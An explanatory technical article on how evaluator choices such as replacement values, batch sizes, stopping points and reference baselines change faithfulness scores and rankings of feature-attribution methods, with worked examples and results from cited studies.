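# Researcher Degrees of Freedom in Faithfulness Metrics for Explanations

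## What faithfulness metrics measure and which choices they leave open

A faithfulness metric is a numerical score for how accurately an explanation of a machine-learning model's output reflects the model's behaviour. Researchers use these scores to compare explanation methods, and developers and auditors use them to decide which explanations to rely on. United States law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that reasons drawn from a model must therefore be faithful to that model.

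To compute such a score, the evaluator has to choose settings that neither the model nor the data determines, such as which colour to paint over the part of an image being removed. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They are defensible choices that nobody fixed before the analysis and that can change its conclusion.

### Attributions, rationales and the missing answer key

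The metrics covered here apply to explanations of a single output. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature mattered to that output. In an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the attribution is shown as a heatmap. In a text, they are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a neural network predicts that a batch of concrete will be weak. The attribution shows that low cement content and the concrete's young age contributed to this prediction, while a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them. A selected rationale is a set of features, such as one sentence of a film review, with no numbers attached. An evaluator can turn any attribution into a rationale by keeping the *k* features with the highest numbers.

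There are many attribution methods, and they give different results for the same input. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Someone choosing between these methods wants to know which is most faithful.

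*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which people marked the supporting passages, calls a rationale plausible if it agrees with human judgment and faithful if the model relied on it. On film reviews, the two criteria ranked methods differently. Attention weights (the numbers a network uses to weight its tokens) matched the human markings better than LIME did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when faithfulness was tested by deleting each method's highest-ranked tokens, LIME's deletions lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

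Definitions of faithfulness vary. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it as capturing the model's true decision-making process, while Shanklin and colleagues require only accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. The metrics below use only the model's outputs, so they can measure only its behaviour. Subhash and colleagues also found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, so a shared label is weak evidence that two papers measured the same thing.

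A classifier's label can be checked against what is in the photograph, but explanations usually have no ground truth. Samek and colleagues point out in their 2020 review that to supply it, an expert would need to understand how the network decides, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide. Human annotations of the object are not a reliable substitute, because the network may rely on other parts of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road is correct about the network but scores worse when compared with a box that a person drew around the car. Researchers have built artificial tasks in which they know the relevant inputs, but for an ordinary trained model they usually remove the inputs the explanation marks as important and measure how the output changes.

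### Pixel flipping, step by step

The standard way of doing this is pixel flipping, and it works on text and tables as well as on images:

1. Sort the features from most to least important according to the attribution.
2. Replace the first batch with something that carries no information about the class.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
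4. Replace the next batch as well, record the score again, and go on to a chosen stopping point.
5. Summarise the resulting curve in one number.

If the attribution is faithful, the curve should fall steeply, because the features that the model depends on go first.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the procedure that later image evaluations followed. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the highest-ranked squares one after another with uniform random values, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of randomness and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP scored better than the two older methods they tested, a gradient method and deconvolution. Two configurations took about 36 hours on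 a 20-core workstation. Computers are faster now, but the long running time helps explain why evaluators have tended to pick one group of settings and report that.

A steep curve can also mislead. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, produced by far the fastest initial drop. With 10% of the pixels removed, their example image of a mountain dog had lost most of its class score but still looked almost intact. They interpret this as the procedure finding pixels to which the network is hypersensitive and in effect building an adversarial example, an input changed slightly in a way that makes the model misclassify it. The network really did respond to those pixels, so whether this counts for or against the explanation depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

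### The standard formulas

In what follows, $x$ is the input, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the class it predicted, and $\phi$ is the attribution. Features are removed or restored in order of importance, and $S_k$ is the set of features removed or restored by step $k$, with $S_0$ empty. We write $x^{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x^{S}$ for the input with only those features kept.

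Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores, which are areas under a curve. With $K$ equal steps, the simplest way to compute them is as averages:

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Insertion}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}s\big(x^{S_k}\big)$$

Deletion removes the features an attribution ranks highest, and the score is lower, which is better, the faster this destroys the prediction. Insertion starts from an emptied input and adds the top-ranked features back, and the score is higher, which is better, the faster the prediction returns.

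The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, comes from the 2015 experiments by Samek and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[s(x)-s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big)\Big]$$

This metric rewards a large average drop in $s$. For a single input, it equals $s(x)$ minus the deletion average, so with identical settings the two metrics always rank explanations of the same output identically. Papers that report them as separate tests usually also use different settings for each, and those differences cause any disagreement between the rankings.

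For a rationale $R$, DeYoung and colleagues measure

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s\big(x^{\setminus R}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s\big(x^{R}\big)$$

A rationale scores well on comprehensiveness (higher is better) if the model needs it to make its prediction, and on sufficiency (lower is better) if the rationale alone supports the prediction.

These metrics use an attribution only to order or select features. Two others use the numbers themselves. The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, runs over subsets $S$ of one fixed size:

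$$\mathrm{FC}=\underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s\big(x^{\setminus S}\big)\Big)$$

It rewards attributions whose sums rise and fall in proportion to the drops that removal causes. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is stricter:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

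Here $I$ is a random change to the input, which the evaluator draws from a distribution $\mu_I$. Lower infidelity is better and means that the attributions more accurately predict the size of the resulting change in the score.

The choice of the distribution $\mu_I$ largely determines which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of perturbation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, restates their result that for any fixed distribution the best attribution solves a least-squares problem.

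Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which three of the metrics disagree. The model has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The rationale is always the two highest-ranked features, and infidelity tests one feature at a time. The letters label their three attributions.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
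|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. Attribution A reproduces every single-feature effect exactly but scores worst on the other two metrics because the features interact. The two features with the largest separate effects are not the pair with the largest joint effect.

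### Where researcher degrees of freedom come from

The phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. To show how much flexibility ordinary research practice allows, they ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (*p* = .040), an effect no song could have. The participants were real and the statistical methods legitimate, but the result depended on the researchers' decisions during the study about what to measure, whom to include and what to adjust for.

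In their simulations, a test at the 5% level, which should find a nonexistent effect 5% of the time, found one 9.5% of the time when researchers could choose between two outcome measures or average them. The rate was 7.7% when they could add ten more participants per group if the first result was disappointing, 11.7% when they could choose how to adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three experimental conditions. When they could do all four, it was 60.7%.

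Simmons and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity about the right choice, combined with a wish for a particular answer, and say explicitly that it is not fraud. In about 30 psychology articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and none of those limits is wrong. Their remedy is disclosure, which they say will not help against wilful deception. Unlike a fabricated number, one that rests on a convenient choice is a true report of one analysis among many.

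Random noise is a separate problem, which makes results vary even when the settings stay the same. More data or more repetitions reduce it. The ten repeats in the 2015 pixel-flipping experiments reduced the noise from the random fill, but even a thousand would not have shown whether random fill was a better choice than blur. The two problems can also combine, as in the psychology simulations, where flexible analysis makes noise more likely to be mistaken for a finding.

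Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe the same situation in the evaluation of explanations. Researchers have no ground truth to tune the settings against, and trying them all is impractical, so they borrow settings from similar studies or use their own judgment. The comparison with psychology is limited, though. Simmons and colleagues could simulate data with no effect and count the errors, but researchers can't calculate an equivalent error rate without knowing the true explanations. Two settings that give different results may also both be accurately measuring different things.

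The incentives carry over more directly, since people who propose an attribution method commonly evaluate it too. *RISE* introduced an attribution method together with the deletion and insertion scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reasonably argues for preferring deletion to insertion, because deletion begins near the original image, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary and very unusual image and favours spread-out heatmaps. The paper's own attribution method also leads on deletion, while RISE does well on insertion. This doesn't imply anything improper, but a reader would like to know whether the preference for deletion came before the results.

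### The choices in the order an evaluator meets them

The first choice is the replacement value, because removing a feature from an image means putting something else there. In 2015 Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise, reasoning that a region matters if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, since a classifier can mistake an oval patch of picture on a blank canvas for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, since a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Bhatt and colleagues list other candidates, including the mean of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero. In text, DeYoung and colleagues delete the tokens. Some options are unsuitable in a given setting (black squares on an image with a black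 background may change nothing), but several usually remain.

Researchers must also choose a batch size, the number of pixels to remove at each step. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the model. Some researchers remove 224 pixels per step, the width of the image, which reduces this to 224 runs. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that very small batches can also cause adversarial effects, while large ones make the curve too coarse to compare. Faithfulness correlation needs a subset size for the same reason. It also needs a number of subsets to sample, since there are too many to test them all. For example, 100 patches contain about 17 trillion groups of ten.

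The evaluator also needs to choose a stopping point. The 2015 experiments stopped at 15.7% of the image. DeYoung and colleagues either remove as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in the dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The first option introduces human judgment into a metric meant to avoid it, though only through the length of the rationale. The stopping point matters most when curves cross. In the 2020 comparison, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at the start and then levelled off, so stopping early makes the method look better.

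Output scale is easier to overlook. The score can be the probability of the predicted class or its log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0 and 1. For one input and one removal step, the choice cannot change a ranking, because whichever altered input has the lower probability also has the lower log-odds. It can change a ranking when scores are averaged. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.999. Under one attribution, the probability is 0.6 after both the first and second removal steps. Under another, it is still 0.999 after the first step and falls to 0.15 after the second. The second attribution has a lower average probability over the two steps (0.57 against 0.6) but much higher average log-odds (2.6 against 0.4).

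Attribution methods produce numbers on very different ranges, so evaluators often normalise them before a comparison. Multiplying a whole heatmap by a positive constant does not affect the deletion score, because the order of the features stays the same, but it can change infidelity. Doubling every number in attribution A in the table above raises its infidelity from 0 to 39.5 and moves it from first place to last. Taking absolute values can affect even the deletion score, because a feature that counted strongly against the prediction moves to the top of the order.

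The last choice is how to aggregate the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues find that both main options are in regular use: the area under the curve, and the correlation between the attribution sums of the batches and the model's outputs. An attribution that ranks features correctly but gets their proportions wrong can score well on the area and badly on the correlation. The evaluator must also combine results across inputs, usually by taking the mean. Some metrics add a sparsity term, which measures how few features carry most of an explanation's weight and has its own settings.

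A specification is one complete set of these choices. A metric's name fixes only part of the specification, so two papers that both report "deletion" may share only an ordering rule.

### When a changed score becomes a changed ranking

Different specifications nearly always give different numbers, often harmlessly. Petsiuk and colleagues report that every method gets a higher insertion score with blur than with a grey canvas, but the order of the methods may well be the same with both. The serious case is a rank reversal, in which two specifications rank the same pair in opposite orders. Under Shanklin and colleagues' strict definition, which applies to two explanations of the same output, one criterion must score the first explanation as more faithful and the other must score the second as more faithful, so a tie under either does not count.

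In a comparison by Wickstrøm and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blur reversed some pairwise rankings and preserved another. Lower scores are better. LRP's score fell from 25.19 to 19.31, which moved it from last place to first. The score for Saliency, a gradient method, rose from 20.23 to 22.96, and the score for KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution from many partial inputs, rose from 23.94 to 24.87. Saliency beat KernelSHAP both times.

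Those six figures have no error bars, so it is unclear how much of the movement is chance. A difference of 0.1 between two methods on a few dozen images can easily change sign on the next few dozen under the same settings. Before calling a swap a reversal, an evaluator should compute the difference between the two methods on each image, under each specification, and check that the average difference is reliably positive under one and reliably negative under the other. The inputs must also stay the same, because changing the data alone can change the result. In the 2015 experiments, with the same classifier and the same metric, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ordering on one set of scene photographs and, at least initially, clearly better on another.

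The ranking of two attributions can reverse even when the metric stays the same. In the four-feature example, switching off features one at a time in attribution B's order lowers the score by 3 after one feature and by a total of 15 after two. For attribution C, the total drops are 2 and 19. An evaluator who stops after one feature gets an AOPC of 1.5 for B and 1 for C, and so prefers B. After two features, the values are 6 and 7, so C ranks higher. The choice of aggregation can also reverse a ranking. Attribution A's total drops are 12 and 14, so it beats C on AOPC over both steps, 8.7 to 7, but C beats A on the final drop alone, 19 to 14.

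Examples like this one are built to prove that a reversal can happen, and a single case is enough to satisfy the definition that Shanklin and colleagues use. The frequency of reversals with trained models, real data and commonly used attribution methods has to be measured, and it differs from one choice to the next.

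## How the replacement value changes the ranking

Changing the replacement value can reverse a ranking even in a model with two features. Suppose the model is $f = 4a + b$ and the input is $a = 1$, $b = 3$, which scores 7. If an evaluator removes features by setting them to zero, the score drops to 3 without $a$ and to 4 without $b$. The score falls faster when $a$ is removed first, so an attribution that ranks $a$ above $b$ gets the better deletion score, 3.33 against 3.67.

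Now suppose the evaluator replaces each feature with its average in the training data, which is 0.9 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Removing $a$ leaves an output of 6.6, while removing $b$ still leaves 4. An attribution that ranks $b$ above $a$ now scores better, with 4.87 against 5.73, even though the model, the input and the two attributions are the same as before.

Both results are correct. The model has a large weight on $a$, so this input scores 4 points more than it would with $a = 0$. But 1 is an ordinary value for $a$, and the input scores only 0.4 points more than it would with an average $a$. Replacing $a$ with a value below its average can also reverse the ranking. If $b$ is still replaced by zero, any replacement for $a$ above 0.25 is enough.

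### What linear models prove

The same arithmetic works for any linear model. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and replacement value $r_i$, removing it lowers the score by

$$d_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

regardless of which other features have already gone. When the evaluator removes $K$ features one at a time, the deletion score is

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=s(x)-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{p=1}^{K}(K-p+1)\,d_{(p)}$$

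where $d_{(p)}$ is the drop from the feature removed in position $p$. The first feature to go counts $K$ times, because it stays out for every later step, and the last one counts once. The score is therefore lowest when the features go in descending order of $d_i$. Since $d_i$ contains $r_i$, choosing the replacement values also chooses the winning order.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use linear models to work out which attribution methods get the best possible deletion score. Their first proposition is about replacement by zero, where $d_i$ becomes $w_i x_i$. They show that four methods rank the features of a linear model in exactly this order:

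- Gradient × Input multiplies each feature by its gradient, which in a linear model is its weight.
- Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop.
- Integrated Gradients, started from an input of zeros, gives the same products.
- RISE averages the model's score over random masks that keep feature $i$. This gives $c + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sum_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i\big)$, where $c$ is the model's constant term. Only the last term differs between features, so the order is again the same.

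Saliency uses the gradient alone, so it ranks features by $w_i$ and does worse whenever that order differs.

In their second proposition, Picard and colleagues consider an evaluator who adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it. They state that Saliency then gets the lowest deletion score, along with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The sign is wrong, because the noise averages $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and adding it to feature $i$ raises the expected score by $\tfrac{1}{2}w_i$. Putting the largest weights first gives the highest expected deletion score, which is the worst result. The error is in the last step of the proof, where they need to minimise a sum whose earlier terms have larger multipliers but arrange the weights from largest to smallest, which maximises it.

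The proposition does hold for noise with a negative average, such as uniform noise between −1 and 0. If the noise averages zero, every order ties in expectation. Correcting the sign leaves their wider point intact, because the best order still depends on what the evaluator does to a removed feature. The two-feature model shows this:

| Treatment of a removed feature | Expected drop from $a$ | Expected drop from $b$ | Best order |
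|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 4 | 3 | $a$, $b$ |
| Replace with the feature's average | 0.4 | 3 | $b$, $a$ |
| Replace with uniform noise from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2.5 | $b$, $a$ |
| Add uniform noise from 0 to 1 | −2 | −0.5 | $b$, $a$ |
| Add uniform noise from −1 to 0 | 2 | 0.5 | $a$, $b$ |

The proposition concerns adding noise to a feature, but in the experiments Picard and colleagues replaced the pixels with noise. In a linear model, replacement gives an expected drop of $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and no general advantage to Saliency.

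The same argument applies to insertion, because restoring a feature to an emptied input adds back the same $d_i$. In a linear model, the best order for deletion is therefore also the best order for insertion, so insertion rankings should be just as sensitive to the replacement value as deletion rankings are.

### Rankings on trained image models

On trained networks, Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement value substantially changed the deletion ranking, as they expected, but changed the insertion ranking much less. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They tried 11 replacement values, including black, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequency components. They computed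 the insertion ranking from 14,000 explanations.

They repeated the test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unstable as before. Insertion was slightly unstable too, and was more sensitive to the replacement value than it had been with the ResNet50.

Insertion's stability is not a good reason to prefer it, since a metric that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable and worthless. Picard and colleagues attribute that stability to how the network responds to insertion's unnatural starting images. If they are right, insertion would be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

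They plot the rankings but do not test whether individual swaps are statistically significant. With over 2,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain a method moving many places, but it could explain swaps between methods with nearly equal scores.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared a handful of attribution methods and a random ordering under 40 set-ups. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important features first and 23 when they removed the least important first. In one example, Integrated Gradients came first, ahead of LRP and Saliency, when they filled the removed patches with pieces of another training photograph. It came last when they used a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to fill the patches with plausible content instead. LRP beat Saliency both times.

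The 40 set-ups that Blücher and colleagues tested combined five replacements with four patch sizes and two networks. How close a ranking came to the most common one correlated equally with the replacement and the number of patches (0.57 each), and less with the network (0.23). The figure for the replacement is inflated, because the five options have no natural order and the researchers reported the highest correlation that any ordering gave. They also used only 100 images and counted any swap as a new ranking, so some of the 17 rankings probably differ by chance. They conclude that an adversary could in principle make the case for any method by picking a suitable set-up. The number of rankings alone doesn't establish that, because many different rankings can have the same method in first place.

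Stassin, Englebert and colleagues had already measured how much the replacement value matters for individual metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023). They tested nine attribution methods and three dummies, such as a random heatmap, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value, and compared the results using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two lists order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair oppositely, and about 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

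Their most striking example compares pixel flipping with monotonicity, which measures how consistently the model's confidence rises as features return in order of increasing importance. Tau between the two metrics was −0.67 when white replaced the removed pixels and −0.01 when uniform noise did. Stassin and colleagues correlate the raw scores, and a good method scores low on pixel flipping and high on monotonicity, so a negative tau indicates agreement. With white, the metrics agreed on the order of about five pairs of methods in six. With uniform noise, they agreed on about half, as two unrelated rankings would. Someone using both metrics as a cross-check would therefore have found support for the ranking only with white.

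Stassin and colleagues also compared each metric with itself under different replacements. For pixel flipping and monotonicity, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that, ignoring ties, more than 40% of the pairs changed order. Selectivity, which works like pixel flipping but removes square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, was much steadier. Its tau was always above 0.85, so at most about 7% of pairs changed order. The choice of replacement may matter less when a metric removes patches instead of scattered pixels. It can still matter a lot, though, since Blücher and colleagues also removed patches when Integrated Gradients fell from first place to last.

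### What a replacement leaves in the image

Replacement values differ in how much information they remove. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a classifier that identifies a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They divided the photograph into segments and covered all but one. The probability was still 77% when they painted each covered segment in its own average colour, the default in LIME, but 9% when they painted the covered segments black. Average colours leave visible edges between neighbouring segments, and here the edges and colours were enough for the classifier to recognise the dog.

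The replacement value can change the ranking because it does not alter every feature's effect by the same proportion. Painting a segment in its own average colour changes fur or foliage a great deal but hardly changes a clear sky, so a test that uses average colours or blur gives better scores to attributions that highlight texture. Painting a segment black changes a bright sky completely but hardly changes a shadow, so a test that uses black gives better scores to attributions that highlight bright areas. Sokol and Flach point out that smaller segments are more likely to have a uniform colour, so covering them with their average removes less.

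It can also be hard to tell from a paper which replacement the researchers used. Stassin and colleagues use "random" for values between 0 and 1 and "uniform" for values between the lowest and highest in the image or patch, whereas Picard and colleagues use "uniform" for values between 0 and 1. "Zero" is ambiguous too. It means black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but many image networks, including those that Stassin and colleagues tested, receive images with the average colour of the training data already subtracted. For these networks, zero is that average colour, a brownish grey.

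### When the attribution method uses the same value

Many attribution methods need a replacement value of their own, in addition to the one used in the faithfulness test. Researchers often call both values the "baseline". Here, "reference" means the value inside the attribution method, and "replacement" means the value in the test. A method has an advantage when the two match.

In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference $x'$ gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If the test uses the same value as its replacement, this attribution is exactly $d_i$, the drop that the test measures, so no other order can do better. In the two-feature model, Integrated Gradients ranks $a$ first with a zero reference and $b$ first with the feature averages as its reference, and each version scores best on the test whose replacement values match its reference.

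Part of the argument also applies to neural networks, even though they are not linear. If the test uses the same replacement as Occlusion and removes one feature at a time, its first step repeats a measurement Occlusion has already made, so no method can choose a better first feature. Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, average the effect of adding a feature to many subsets of the others, with reference values replacing the missing features. The test also runs the network on inputs with some features original and the rest replaced. When the test's replacement values match the reference values, the attribution therefore summarises the network's responses to the same type of input that the test uses.

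For Integrated Gradients on a neural network, the connection is looser. The formula is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions always add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, which is also the total drop in a deletion test that replaces every feature with its reference value. Between $x$ and $x'$, however, the method uses faded versions of the whole image, while the test uses images with some pixels replaced and the rest intact. Some evaluators use a metric that checks whether attributions add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one such metric and notes that methods built to have this property pass trivially.

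If a feature already equals its reference value, the first factor in the formula, $x_i - x'_i$, is zero, and so is the feature's attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, where a black reference gives no importance to the black parts of the whale. Another example is a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar no importance in the model's prediction that the patient is at high risk. A deletion test that also replaces blood sugar with zero would change nothing, so it would appear to confirm the attribution instead of revealing the problem.

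Some methods use a reference value that their users never set. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that Gradient × Input and LRP can both be interpreted as implicitly using zero as the reference. An evaluator who chooses zero as the replacement value may therefore favour these methods without realising it.

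Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage directly by computing Shapley values on a ResNet50 with four different fillings, then running a deletion test with each of the same four. The table shows how much worse, in thousandths, each version's deletion score was than the score of the version whose filling matched the test's.

| Filling inside the Shapley values | Test: dataset's mean colour | Test: another photograph | Test: a colour from the image | Test: inpainting |
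|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's mean colour | 0 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Another photograph | 1.4 | 0 | 5.2 | −0.7 |
| A colour from the image | 1.4 | 11.2 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Inpainting from nearby pixels | 11.4 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 0 |

The version whose replacement value matches the test's comes first in three of the four tests and falls 0.0007 short of first in the other. Of the mean colour and inpainting versions, each beats the other by about 0.011 in its matching test. Both are settings of one attribution method, so the difference shows how much of a score can come from the match alone, not whether Shapley values are a good method.

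The 0.011 advantage from matching is small compared with many of the gaps between methods. In a separate deletion test with diffusion inpainting, for example, LRP beat Saliency by 0.06. Matching made a larger difference on a score that combines removing the most important features first with removing the least important first. With inpainting from nearby pixels as the replacement, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching filling and 0.40 with the worst of the others, both above LRP's 0.35. Matching did not guarantee a higher rank, since PredDiff, which removes one feature at a time, used the matching filling and scored 0.33, slightly less than LRP.

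The replacement value is more likely to change the ranking when methods have similar scores. None of the Shapley versions in the diffusion test used a diffusion model internally, so none matched the test's replacement method exactly. Measured as an improvement over a random order, the Shapley version filled with other photographs scored 0.22, LRP scored 0.21, and the Shapley version filled with the mean colour scored 0.20. A researcher could truthfully report that Shapley values did better or worse than LRP, depending on which fill the Shapley values used.

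Sturmfels and colleagues found a similar pattern for Integrated Gradients on 1,000 photographs. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. A blurred copy of the photograph did equally well as a reference when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. They wondered whether a noise reference would likewise do better when the test replaced pixels with noise, but did not test this. Such matches also complicate other results, such as the swap between noise and blur in the MNIST comparison by Wickstrøm and colleagues, because changing the replacement can create a match for one method and remove it for another.

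The reference can also reverse the ranking of related methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares ordinary Integrated Gradients with two variants that take different paths from the reference to the image. It scores them on 500 ImageNet photographs by insertion score minus deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero reference | Mean-colour reference | Blurred reference |
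|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral variant, which the paper introduces, has the highest average and varies least. It leads with a zero or blurred reference, but the guided variant leads with the mean colour. Ordinary Integrated Gradients is far behind the guided variant with a zero reference and slightly ahead of it with a blurred one. The two narrowest of these leads, 0.007 and 0.010, have no error bars and could be noise. Ordinary Integrated Gradients improves by much more than either, from 0.156 to 0.304. A paper that compares a new method with "Integrated Gradients" at its default reference may be beating an unusually weak version of it.

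Whether a match is unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a lender wants to explain why an applicant scored lower than a typical approved applicant, typical approved applicants are the right reference and the right replacement. A method that uses them deserves its better score because it addresses the comparison the lender cares about. The case for separating the two values is strongest when the ranking is supposed to show which method is best in general, because a match then gives some methods an advantage unrelated to how they work.

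Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, take the second view and treat the match as a confound. They varied the reference and the replacement separately on five tabular datasets. They scored each explanation by the area between its deletion curve and the curve for a random order, where a larger area is better. For explanations of individual rows, the average score was 0.229 when the references were training examples from the opposite class, 0.195 for a general sample of the training data, 0.081 for the median of each feature and 0.037 for the row's nearest neighbours. The median came third even though it was the only reference that also served as a replacement, which it did in one of the three tests.

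Hameed and colleagues then gave three attribution methods the same sample of training data as their reference and used the median as the replacement. Most of the curves were similar, except those for KernelSHAP on two of the five datasets. In these experiments, changing the reference often mattered more than changing the method. The models were small two-layer networks, so the result may not extend to large image classifiers.

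### A medical example with close scores

Ranking reversals are easy to overstate when the leading methods score almost the same. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing 5% of the image at a time, and compared four ways of removing a patch.

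Three of these fill the patch with a fixed brightness. "Black" and "white" are ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of any scan in the test set. Minimum intensity is the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations instead of filling it. Lower scores are better, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

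| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 [0.348, 0.363] | 0.476 [0.438, 0.514] | 0.409 [0.383, 0.435] | 0.512 [0.479, 0.546] |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 [0.346, 0.358] | 0.377 [0.362, 0.391] | 0.373 [0.358, 0.389] | 0.412 [0.394, 0.430] |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 [0.340, 0.353] | 0.327 [0.311, 0.342] | 0.342 [0.327, 0.357] | 0.336 [0.318, 0.355] |
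| Grad-CAM | 0.347 [0.338, 0.356] | 0.323 [0.304, 0.342] | 0.332 [0.314, 0.350] | 0.336 [0.314, 0.358] |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 [0.351, 0.366] | 0.388 [0.366, 0.410] | 0.383 [0.362, 0.403] | 0.417 [0.390, 0.444] |

The paper also tests two versions of a method called GMAR, which never scored close to the best method. It reports conflicting attention-masking scores for them, 0.412 for both in one table and about 0.446 in another.

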